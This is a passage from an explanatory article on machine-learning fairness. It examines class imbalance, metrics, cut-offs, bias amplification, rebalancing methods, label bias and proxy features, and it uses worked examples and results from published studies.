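Such a model has a true positive rate of zero, so checking that rate reveals the problem. But a high true positive rate isn't enough to show that a model works well. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) gives an example of 1,000 customers, one of whom behaves irregularly. A model that flags all of them has a true positive rate of 100% and could trigger 999 unnecessary investigations.

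Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have the disease, and a model finds 80 of them but also flags 495 healthy people (5%). Its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the useless model's 99%. Only 14% of the people it flags are ill. One measure that combines all four counts is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of people the model correctly and wrongly clears. The result is 0.32 here, compared with 0 by convention for a model that never predicts the disease. The coefficient depends on class balance, although Glauner and colleagues call it insensitive to class imbalance. It would be 0.76 if half the people were ill and the model had the same true and false positive rates. It is therefore a poor way to compare groups with different base rates.

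Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is, so when the outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false.

### Why a model avoids predicting a rare outcome

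Sometimes a model favors the more common outcome because it has not learned enough. In *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, Gu and Oelke (2019) imagine an employer who interviews everyone with high scores in at least two of four skills, so the right answer is always clear. A neural network trained on data with 10% invitations was still biased toward rejection. When half of the training examples were invitations, the network invited close to the right share of applicants, though it sometimes chose the wrong ones.

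In other cases the model has learned well, but hardly anyone's predicted probability reaches 50%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated outcomes that affected 1% of people. With a cut-off of 50%, the typical model identified none of the people affected. Yet these models ranked people by risk at least as well as models trained on artificially balanced data. The problem was the cut-off, which can also make a model's results differ between two groups.

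### The same evidence, different decisions

Suppose a clinic treats patients who are more likely than not to have an illness. The illness affects 10% of group A and 5% of group B. A blood test is positive for 60% of ill people and 5% of healthy people in both groups, so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 60/5, or 12.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 5% |
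| Odds before the test | 1 to 9 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds after a positive test | 12 to 9 | 12 to 19 |
| Probability after a positive test | 57% | 39% |
| Decision with a cut-off of 50% | Treat | Don't treat |

With 10,000 people in each group, the clinic would treat 600 of the 1,000 ill people in group A and none of the 500 in group B. The equal opportunity gap is 60 percentage points, although the test works equally well for everyone. The gap is so large because the test has only two possible results. A model with more detailed evidence would find some cases in group B, but it would still require stronger evidence there than in group A.

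Hiding the groups from the model doesn't reliably help. If the two groups are equal in size, 900 of the 1,825 people with positive tests are ill, or 49.3%. The clinic would then treat nobody, and the gap would be zero because ill people in both groups would go untreated. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations. As the outcome became rarer in one group, the equal opportunity gap first grew and then shrank because the true positive rate fell in both groups.

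A model that isn't given people's group can still produce a gap if ill people in group B tend to have different symptoms from ill people in group A. Ma and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers added ill people from group B until the base rates matched. If, among ill people, only those in group B had a certain set of symptoms, the odds of illness for anyone with those symptoms would rise by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which would raise a probability of 39% to 57%. The odds would not change for symptoms that, among ill people, only those in group A had.

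### Whether the difference is discrimination

If the base rates are real, 39% is an accurate probability. The clinic applies one standard to everyone, and treating all positive tests in group B would mean treating more healthy people than ill ones. But an ill person in group B goes without treatment that someone in group A with the same test result would get, because other people in group B fall ill less often.

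Using a group's base rate is easier to defend in medicine, where it can help the patient, than in hiring. If an employer rejects a qualified applicant because fewer people in their group are qualified, the applicant misses out on a job because of facts about other people, even though the prediction may be just as accurate as in medicine.

Even in medicine, the clinic has to justify its cut-off. A cut-off of 50% makes sense only if missing an ill patient is as bad as treating a healthy one. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, a cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. With any cut-off below 38%, the clinic would treat patients who test positive in both groups. Even if the base rates are real, the gap between the groups depends on how the clinic weighs the two errors.

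The defense based on accuracy fails if the base rates come from biased records. Suppose that 10% of group B is also ill, but doctors diagnose only half of these people, so the records show a base rate of 5%. Among people in group B who test positive, 57% will be ill but only 29% will have a diagnosis. A model trained on the diagnoses will learn the lower figure, and the clinic would then refuse treatment to people who meet its own standard.

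A recorded rate of 5% could be accurate, or it could be too low because cases were missed. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives postpartum depression as an example. Researchers disagree about whether its true rate differs by race and ethnicity, and doctors are less likely to screen or treat mothers from minority groups. A low recorded rate among these mothers could therefore reflect missed diagnoses.

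### When predictions are more skewed than the data

The clinic's model also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Illness is five percentage points more common in group A, but the model selects 10.5% of group A and none of group B. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that a model's predictions are more skewed than its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of English language learners, breaks amplification down into errors. With false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as shares of each group, the calculation for the clinic is

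amplification = (FP_A − FN_A) − (FP_B − FN_B) = (4.5 − 4) − (0 − 5) = 5.5 points

Nearly all of it comes from the ill people the model misses in group B.

In the best-known example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Men Also Like Shopping*, 2017) trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training set but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Men's share of people serving fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Across all activities, the model amplified the gender imbalance by an average of five percentage points.

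That model is long out of date, but the cause is simple. If two thirds of the cooks in training were women, "woman" is the best guess whenever a picture doesn't show clearly who is cooking, so the model predicts "woman" for all such pictures rather than two thirds of them. Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect by requiring the model's overall predictions to stay close to the training proportions. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities, with almost no loss of accuracy, but raised men's share of the predicted cooks only to 20%.

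In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when models amplify the bias in their training data. They created two artificial groups by inverting some images in standard collections, and controlled how closely the groups matched the labels. Amplification occurred mainly when a model could recognize an image's group more easily than its label. It was strongest early in training, when the model relied on the group to predict the label. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and label, the early predictions were less skewed than the data.

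Models that were too simple amplified the skew most, and very large ones amplified it more than those in between. More training data usually helped. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the amplification to a shortage of data, which leads training to give weakly predictive features too much weight. Removing some of those features reduced amplification without harming accuracy. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that in image generators, changing the settings used to produce images can increase or reduce amplification without retraining the model.

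A model with no amplification can still be unfair. If an employer's records show that it hired men twice as often as equally qualified women, a model that recommends candidates in the same ratio has an amplification of zero.

### Ways to rebalance the outcomes

Developers have several ways to make a model give more weight to a rare outcome. The table shows five of them applied to a training set of 100 people with the outcome and 1,900 without it.

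| Remedy | What the model learns from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 100 people with the outcome and 100 without | Discards 1,800 people |
| Oversampling | 1,900 examples with the outcome, mostly copies, and 1,900 without | The model may memorize the copied people |
| Synthetic examples | 100 real and 1,800 invented people with the outcome, and 1,900 without | The invented people may be unrealistic |
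| Class weights | The original 2,000 people, with each of the 100 counting 19 times | A few unusual people can have too much influence |
| Moving the cut-off | The original 2,000 people | Doesn't help if the model can't rank people well |

The usual way to invent examples is SMOTE, a method from 2002. It picks a person with the outcome, finds one of the most similar people who also has it, and places a new example at a random point between them:

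x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1

If the two people are 40 and 60 years old and λ is 0.25, the invented person is 45. The other features move a quarter of the way too, which can produce impossible combinations. If all 100 real cases come from one group, the invented ones will also describe that group.

SMOTE can also make test results look better than they should. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that use it rebalance the whole dataset before setting aside test cases. The test set then contains invented people, some of them based on people in the training set.

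### Inflated probabilities

All of these remedies except moving the cut-off change the base rate the model is trained on. Raising that rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 multiplies everyone's predicted odds by about 19. A real risk of 5% then appears as 50%, and a real risk of 10% as 68%. A cut-off of 50% on these inflated figures selects the same people as a cut-off of 5% on the original ones.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for tumors in or near the ovaries. About 20% of the tumors were malignant. With the original data and a cut-off of 50%, a standard model detected 31% of the malignant tumors and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones. Rebalancing the data had almost the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 19%. With either change, the models detected 69–75% of the malignant tumors and wrongly flagged 22–26% of the benign ones. All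 the models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80.

The models trained on the original data gave well-calibrated probabilities, but the rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four, close to the ratio of benign to malignant tumors in the training data. On a measure that weighs needed referrals against unnecessary ones, a doctor who used the rebalanced models to refer patients for specialist surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more would have done worse than one who referred nobody.

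Later studies extended these results to other kinds of model. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Rebalancing slightly lowered the typical AUC, by 0.002 to 0.01, and made the probabilities less accurate. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.027 to 0.184. The clearest exception was a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also made its probabilities much less accurate.

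Liu's *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favorable to SMOTE. In models built from many decision trees, SMOTE had a small effect on calibration, and the improvement in ranking usually outweighed it. Undersampling was much worse. On a dataset with 70 common outcomes for each rare one, it raised the average calibration error from under one percentage point to almost 40.

Researchers also disagree about whether adjusting the probabilities afterward is enough. Adjustment reduced the error by up to 66% in Liu's tests and corrected the average overestimate in van den Goorbergh's simulations. But Andersen and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and others in which standard adjustments did not fully correct the probabilities. After undersampling, a developer can in principle divide the odds by the factor that rebalancing introduced. Liu found that this doesn't work for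 SMOTE, because the invented people change what a typical case looks like as well as how common cases are.

Moving the cut-off is therefore the better first choice for a model that already ranks people well, because it requires no retraining and developers can reverse it. Rebalancing is worth trying when a model has failed to learn the rare outcome, as in the invented hiring example, but the developer should then check the model's predicted probabilities on data with the original proportions.

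### How rebalancing affects the gap between groups

Rebalancing outcomes without regard to group can widen the differences between groups. Suppose the clinic's training set has 8,000 people from group A, 800 of them ill, and 2,000 from group B, 100 of them ill. Oversampling adds 8,200 copies of ill people's records to match the 9,100 healthy people, with 7,289 copies from group A and 911 from group B. The difference between the groups' base rates grows from five percentage points to 18.

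The next table shows the probabilities a model would learn from this training set after different kinds of rebalancing.

| Training set | Group A, positive test | Group B, positive test | Group A, no test | Group B, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 39% | 10% | 5% |
| Ill and healthy people equal overall | 93% | 86% | 53% | 35% |
| Every combination of group and illness equal | 92% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
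| Weighted so that both groups have the overall rate of illness | 54% | 54% | 9% | 9% |

With a cut-off of 50%, balancing the outcomes overall removes the gap among people with positive tests, because the clinic now treats them in both groups. But it creates a gap among untested people. The clinic would treat all of them in group A and none in group B, knowing only their group. Whether rebalancing widens the overall gap depends on how many people are near the new dividing line.

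*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) reports that four common methods of balancing outcomes all worsened fairness scores on Adult, a widely used dataset about income. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) explains that such methods can add more examples from the privileged group, which increases the existing skew.

Balancing every combination of group and outcome avoids this. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing classes and groups matched the best specialized methods at improving accuracy for the group a model served worst. But Ma and colleagues note that a gap can remain if people with the outcome have different features in each group. Their results also became unstable when a combination had very few real examples.

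Giving both groups the same apparent base rate has a cost if their real rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues measured it using a popular method of weighting by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each person the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the clinic's data, an ill person in group B counts as 1.8 people (0.2 × 0.09 / 0.01), and an ill person in group A counts as 0.9. Both groups then have a rate of 9%, as in the last row of the table.

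The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels and a minority group that made up 20% of the population. When the outcome was less common in the minority (7%, compared with 10% in the majority), weighting reduced the share of the minority's cases that the model missed by 11 percentage points. When the outcome was more common in the minority (13.5%), weighting raised that share from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal this harm.

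Weighting moves both groups' predictions toward the overall rate, which is always closer to the majority's rate, so the minority's predictions change more. Balancing within groups therefore helps most when a disadvantaged group has few recorded cases, particularly if doctors or officials missed others. It does the most harm to a small group whose higher rate is real.

### How people respond to an unbalanced model's advice

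Most of these studies treat a model's prediction as the final decision, but often a person sees the prediction and then decides. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They chose a diagnosis, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer. Each participant judged 60 cases with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with advice from a model whose training set was about 90% dengue. The researchers chose cases so that each model's advice was correct exactly half the time.

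| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was wrong and switched to correct advice | 55% | 12% |
| Participant was right and rejected wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

People rejected more of the unbalanced model's bad advice, but they also ignored most of its good advice. This was partly reasonable, because the researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe.

Participants still picked up some of the model's skew. Imbalance doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold after seeing the advice. As the trials went on, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice, a change that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

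The experiment was small, used invented patients and did not include doctors. A model that is wrong half the time is also unusually easy to distrust. People might notice the skew less in a more accurate model and follow its advice more often.

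## Finding which source caused a disparity

A dataset can have several faults at once, and a model's output rarely shows which one caused a disparity. In *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) used webcams to record 112 students aged 18 to 30 watching videos. Crowd workers then rated how engaged the students looked in 9,068 ten-second clips, using four levels from "very low" to "very high".

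*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model* (Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues, 2025) used the clips to train a model for teachers of online classes. The top two levels accounted for 94% of the ratings, and men outnumbered women by 2.3 to 1. The most common rating was "high" for men and "very high" for women. The model never predicted either of the lower levels, and it rated 43% of women's clips "very high", compared with 23% of men's.

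Counting is enough to establish the class imbalance and the shortage of women. Only 520 clips have one of the lower ratings, which probably explains why the model never predicted those ratings. The 32 women appear in roughly 90 clips each, and a model learns much less from 90 clips of one woman than from 90 clips of different women.

Counting top ratings can't show whether the raters favored women. Suppose 60 of every 100 clips of women have the top rating. The raters may be right about all 60, or perhaps only 45 show a very engaged woman and the raters overrated the other 15. If those 15 look the same on video as the 45, the data will be identical in both cases, and so will any model trained on it. Chance may also play a part, because a sample of 32 women may not be typical.

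Thiering and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to tell these cases apart, yet they conclude that an ideal model would give men and women the same distribution of ratings. That doesn't follow, because if the women in a class really are more engaged, such a model would mislead their teacher. Choosing equal ratings means judging that reporting a false difference is worse than hiding a real one.

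A similar problem can arise even when researchers create the data themselves. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) discusses a 2023 method for generating synthetic data with known faults. The method has separate settings for label errors caused by poor measurement and those caused by past discrimination. But the two settings have the same mathematical effect, so no analysis of the resulting data could show which one produced it.

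### Adding faults on purpose

Researchers can learn more by adding one known fault to a dataset and measuring what changes. For this reason, Baumann (2025) recommends studying types of bias in isolation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. In the simplest case, removing nine in ten of group B's applicants at random from the invented employer's data created no gap, because both groups followed the same pattern and enough of group B remained to show it.

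In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and colleagues ran such experiments on seven real datasets, five of records and two of medical images. They either removed members of a disadvantaged group or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They altered only the data used to build the models, not the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table shows the average equal opportunity gap, where 0.08 means eight percentage points. The last column shows how well a separate model could predict a person's group from the other features, measured by AUC (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect).

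| Outcome and disadvantaged group | No added fault | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffense, Black defendants (Compas) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
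| Low crime rate, non-white communities (Crime) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people (Folktables) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under (German) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women (NIH) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumors, people with very dark skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

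Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap only for women in Adult and NIH. Removing 80% of the women from Adult left the gap at 0.09, almost unchanged. Adult has more than 30,000 people, so well over a thousand women would have remained in the training set. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a group's share of a large dataset than about groups with only a few dozen members.

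Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap, and the true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 29% to 37%. A likely reason is that 45% of married people in Adult have high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people is more likely to predict a high income for anyone.

Wrong labels did more damage. In Adult, changing a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman did. The main exception seems to be Compas, where the gap was slightly smaller with all the labels changed than with none. But a developer who measured only the gap would have missed that the model had become much worse for both groups. Its true positive rate fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants.

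Ceccon and colleagues also asked whether a group with some wrong labels should be in the training set. With 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. This evidence is limited because the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for unmarried people, and leaving them out had narrowed the gap even with the original labels. Still, the results show that adding more members of a group can fail to narrow the gap, or even widen it, if nobody has checked their labels.

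### Why proxy features make label bias worse

The last column of the table helps explain why wrong labels did more damage in some datasets. Among the four datasets' comparisons, the ones with the largest gaps after all labels were changed had other features that revealed the group almost perfectly. The gap changed little in Compas and Folktables, where those features revealed much less about the group.

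For a person with features x, the chance of a positive label is

P(label | x) = P(A | x) × P(label | x, A) + P(B | x) × P(label | x, B)

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) uses this equation to explain how a model learns from medical images of different groups. If the group can't be predicted from x at all, the model has to average the two groups' labels. If the group can be predicted perfectly from x, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including one based on wrong labels for one of the groups.

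Suppose again that managers recorded 30% of group B's successes as failures. Among applicants with strong records, 67% of group A but only 47% of group B have a positive label. Across both groups, the figure is 63%, so a model that can't distinguish the groups accepts all of these applicants. Now suppose the data also record whether an applicant attended a certain college, as 80% of group B did.

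| | 10% of group A attended | 3% of group A attended |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of the college's strong applicants | 67% | 87% |
| Share of them labeled successes | 53% | 49% |
| Decision on the college's strong applicants | Accept | Reject |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 51 points |

The managers' labels are equally wrong in both columns. In the second column, the college identifies group B well enough for the model to learn the managers' prejudice, and the model rejects four fifths of group B's strong applicants. The model also rejects the few members of group A who went to that college.

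Ceccon and colleagues tested this by removing features one at a time, starting with those most closely related to the group, until a model could no longer predict group membership. As membership became harder to predict, the same number of wrong labels changed the gap less. This pattern was clearer in the Adult dataset, which started with stronger proxy features.

A medical image may reveal the patient's group even if no proxy feature is recorded. The primer reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99 for predicting the group from images, across 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) examines how a model trained on doctors' diagnoses is affected if they miss a disease more often in one group. The model's true positive rate falls mainly for that group when the images reveal it, but the errors can spread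 to other patients when they don't.

A small gap may mean that everyone is getting worse predictions, as happened with Compas. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that a group's size and its separability had distinct effects when 30% of the group's labels were wrong. The study used mammograms and defined the groups by hardware, so its results may not apply to groups defined by race or age. It also warns that a clinic using biased validation labels to choose a cut-off can build the bias into that choice too.

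### When biased labels make groups easier to separate

Label bias can also cause separability. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline objects in pictures. Using 30,000 pictures of faces, they shrank the labeled outlines in a chosen share of the women's pictures and left the men's unchanged. As that share rose from none to all, the distance between the model's average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The pictures had not changed, so the extra separation came from the labels.

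A developer who measures how separable the groups are inside a trained model could mistake this effect for a property of the pictures. Ceccon's AUC avoids this problem because it comes from a separate model trained only to predict the group.

The experiment also shows that a gap measured on faulty labels can be badly misleading. Parikh and colleagues scored each predicted outline by dividing the area it shared with the labeled outline by the total area covered by either. They could compare the results with the original outlines, which a developer would not normally have.

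| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the faulty labels | Gap measured on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The measured gap narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 while the real gap tripled. Presumably, the model had learned to draw the smaller outlines in the faulty labels, so its predictions matched them better. A developer who had just tried a fairness correction might have taken the drop as a success.

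### Is underrepresentation overemphasized?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize underrepresentation in training data. Their results support this for groups in which the same features predict the outcome in the same way. In Folktables, a model trained only on white people still identified 78% of employed non-white people, compared with 79% when the training set included non-white people. Whatever predicts employment among white people in these data, such as age or education, evidently works about as well for others.

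Face recognition is different, because details that distinguish two white men may not distinguish two Black women. The results for Chinese algorithms and East Asian faces fit this explanation but don't prove it. In Ceccon's experiments with skin images, there may also be a harm that the equal opportunity gap understates. Removing people with very dark skin significantly changed the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), from −0.01 to 0.03.

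Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased, but by this they mean only a random sample of the original dataset, as a footnote explains, so any faults in the original labels remain. The Compas labels come from records of reoffending, which have all the problems of re-arrest data, and software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, which can also contain mistakes. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding faults to data that may already have them.

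There is also no common scale for comparing the two faults. Changing a fifth of a group's positive labels isn't obviously milder or more realistic than removing a fifth of its members. The researchers always changed labels in one direction and at random, whereas real raters may make mistakes mostly on certain kinds of cases.

The experiments give developers good reason to check labels before paying for more of the same data. But they don't show that a shortage of data is harmless, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. The researchers recommend using scarce, carefully labeled data from a disadvantaged group first to test the model, because errors are hard to detect with too little test data.

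### What existing data can reveal

The checks below start with those that take the least work. A developer who has reason to doubt the labels should skip to the last two, since the others assume the labels are correct.

| Check | Telling result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Train on larger and larger samples | One group's error is still falling | Too few examples |
| Look at scores instead of decisions | The model ranks people well but rarely predicts the rare outcome | Class imbalance and the choice of cut-off |
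| Try a more flexible model | One group's error falls sharply | One rule doesn't fit both groups |
| Ask experts to relabel a sample | One group's labels change more, or mostly in one direction | Label bias |
| Compare labels with an outside measure | People with the same label differ by group | A poor proxy label |

The first check produces a learning curve for each group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit a simpler version of the formula from *Representation Matters*:

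error(g) ≈ α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and each group has its own α, β and δ. Suppose group A's error is 20% with 1,000 examples, 18% with 4,000 and 17% with 16,000, while group B's is 34%, 26% and 22%. Each fourfold increase halves the part of the error that more data can remove, so the two curves approach 16% and 18%. With unlimited data the gap would shrink from 14 points to two, which means most of the original gap comes from a shortage of data. If group B's error had stayed near 34%, collecting more of the same data would waste money.

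In the Adult data, the difference between men and women in the share of high earners whom the model missed (the equal opportunity gap) fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The number of high-earning women in the training data could explain why this result seems to conflict with Ceccon's. A random 1,000 people from Adult include only about 36 such women, which is few enough that the shortage can matter. Roughly 200 would have remained after Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women, and with that many a shortage can have little effect.

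Chen, Johansson and Sontag estimated from the curves that even with unlimited data, the gap in missed high earners would be about four points and the gap in false positive rates about eight. These estimates are uncertain because they extend the curves beyond the data.

### Three parts of a group's error

To explain what remains, Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide each group's error into parts:

error(g) = noise(g) + bias(g) + variance(g)

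The gap between two groups is then the sum of their differences in each part. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, which is narrower than discrimination.

Variance is error that comes from the luck of the sample. If the invented employer had only five strong applicants from group B, 21% of samples would lead a separate model for that group to reject them. The best rule is wrong about 33% of strong applicants, while a model trained on such a small sample would be wrong about 40% on average. More examples would remove the extra seven points. (For yes-or-no predictions, the exact formula puts weights on noise and variance, because a change of prediction sometimes corrects a mistake.)

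Bias is error that remains however much data the model has, because the model can't represent the right rule, as when it is forced to apply group A's pattern to group B. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. If those features predict the outcome less well in one group, the developer needs new features, because neither data on more people nor a better algorithm will close the gap without making predictions worse for somebody.

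Variance is the easiest part to measure, because a developer can retrain the model on different random samples and see how often its prediction for the same person changes. Noise and bias are harder to measure because both depend on the best possible rule, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this rule is usually unknown. Chen, Johansson and Sontag could only put rough bounds on noise. In the Adult dataset, one method put noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that noise contributes substantially to the difference in overall error.

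They also looked for groups in which the gap was unusually large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. The features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

In a study of intensive care records, a group's size was a poor guide to its error rate. The model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which of 25,879 patients would die in the hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, about 10% and 11%, but very different error rates. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a developer could begin by collecting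 more records or more features for cancer patients.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag leave historical bias in the labels out of their analysis, so their method can understate a disparity. When managers mislabel 30% of group B's successes, the rule that best fits the recorded labels rejects the whole group. Measured against those labels, the rule's error rate is 35% for group B and 33% for group A. The method would report a difference of less than two points and attribute all of it to noise. The rule's true error rate for group B is 50%, because it rejects everyone in the group who would succeed.

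### Checking labels against something else

Gupta and colleagues had teams of psychologists rate 1,157 of the engagement clips, and the final crowd ratings matched the psychologists' on 70%. A developer could divide the mismatches by the sex of the person in the clip. If women appear in about 30% of the clips, or 350, and their ratings mismatch at the overall rate, about 105 of their clips would have mismatched ratings. If the crowd rated 75 of those 105 higher than the psychologists did, while its mismatches for men were evenly split between too high and too low, that would be good evidence that the crowd favored women compared with the psychologists.

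Equal results would be less reassuring. Gupta and colleagues excluded crowd workers who disagreed too often with the psychologists' ratings, so the remaining workers may share the psychologists' assumptions. Both groups could also see whether a student was a man or a woman, and might have read the same expression differently on men and women.

Researchers could check the engagement ratings against a measure that does not depend on anyone's impression of a face. They could record new students, test what they knew before and after an educational video, and compare how much men and women learned at each engagement rating. If women rated "very high" learned no more than men rated "high", the ratings might overstate women's engagement. The test would not be conclusive, because people can pay close attention and learn little. It would still be a useful check because its errors would differ from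 the raters' errors, just as laboratory tests are useful for checking diagnoses and road surveys for checking complaints.

### Measures that need no outside evidence

Most developers have no second set of labels, so Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that use only the dataset itself. One is the AUC for predicting a person's group. Another measures underrepresentation by subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's. The engagement data has 2.3 men for every woman, so the difference would be about 0.39. It would be the same for a dataset a thousand times larger with the same ratio, so it can't show whether there are enough women to learn from.

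The measure for label bias, called separation difference, starts from a model's scores. Let AUC(A) be the AUC within group A, and let xAUC(A, B) be the chance that a positive example from group A scores higher than a negative one from group B. Then

SD = ½ [xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A) + AUC(A) − AUC(B)]

A high value means the model separates positive from negative labels better when the positive ones belong to group A. When Ceccon and colleagues added faults to their datasets, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was meant to detect, except that separation difference hardly changed on Compas.

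Separation difference can miss mislabeling, as the applicant example shows. When 30% of group B's successes are mislabeled and the model can tell the groups apart, separation difference is 0.23. It would also be 0.23 if every label were correct and group B's applicants really did succeed less often. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it is exactly zero, although the labels are just as wrong. This may be why it barely changed on Compas, where the features reveal little about race.

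Separation difference also misses prejudice that follows a rule the model can learn, because consistent labeling mistakes, unlike random ones, may not show up in the model's scores. In the earlier example, raters recognized only 20 of 50 qualified women. A model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would score everyone labeled positive above everyone labeled negative, so the separation difference would be zero.

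The AUC for guessing the group has weaknesses too. It would be 0.85 and 0.89 for the two versions of the college example, even though the feature creates no gap in one and a gap of 51 points in the other. It can also be too low if the dataset has few people. When Thiering and colleagues trained a model on the engagement clips to recognize students' sex, it was right about 60% of the time on new students, worse than always guessing "man". A model trained on a larger collection of faces was right about 81% of the time on the same clips, so the video did reveal students' sex, but the 112 students were too few for the first model to learn to recognize it.

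Ceccon and colleagues set no thresholds for the measures, so the measures are better for comparing datasets than for deciding that one is unbiased. The researchers also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

Parikh and colleagues look for individual labels that seem wrong. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest and flag the places where its confident predictions differ from the labels. In the face pictures, this method initially flagged about 3% of the outlined area for both sexes. After they shrank half of the women's outlines, it flagged 15% for women and still about 3% for men. The signal weakened when they shrank all of the women's outlines, because the model had no correct outlines of women to learn from.

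They ran the same check on pictures of skin lesions without adding any faults. It flagged 27% of the outlined area in patients with darker skin and 14% in those with lighter skin. The annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the edges of those lesions may be harder for the model to detect. To find out which, specialists would need to redraw a sample of the outlines for both groups.

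## Choosing a correction that fits the source

A correction that works for one source of disparity can do nothing for another, as the engineer with biased job ratings found when he added more women to his data. The table pairs each source with the correction that addresses it most directly.

| Source of the disparity | Correction | Works if | Sign that it has failed |
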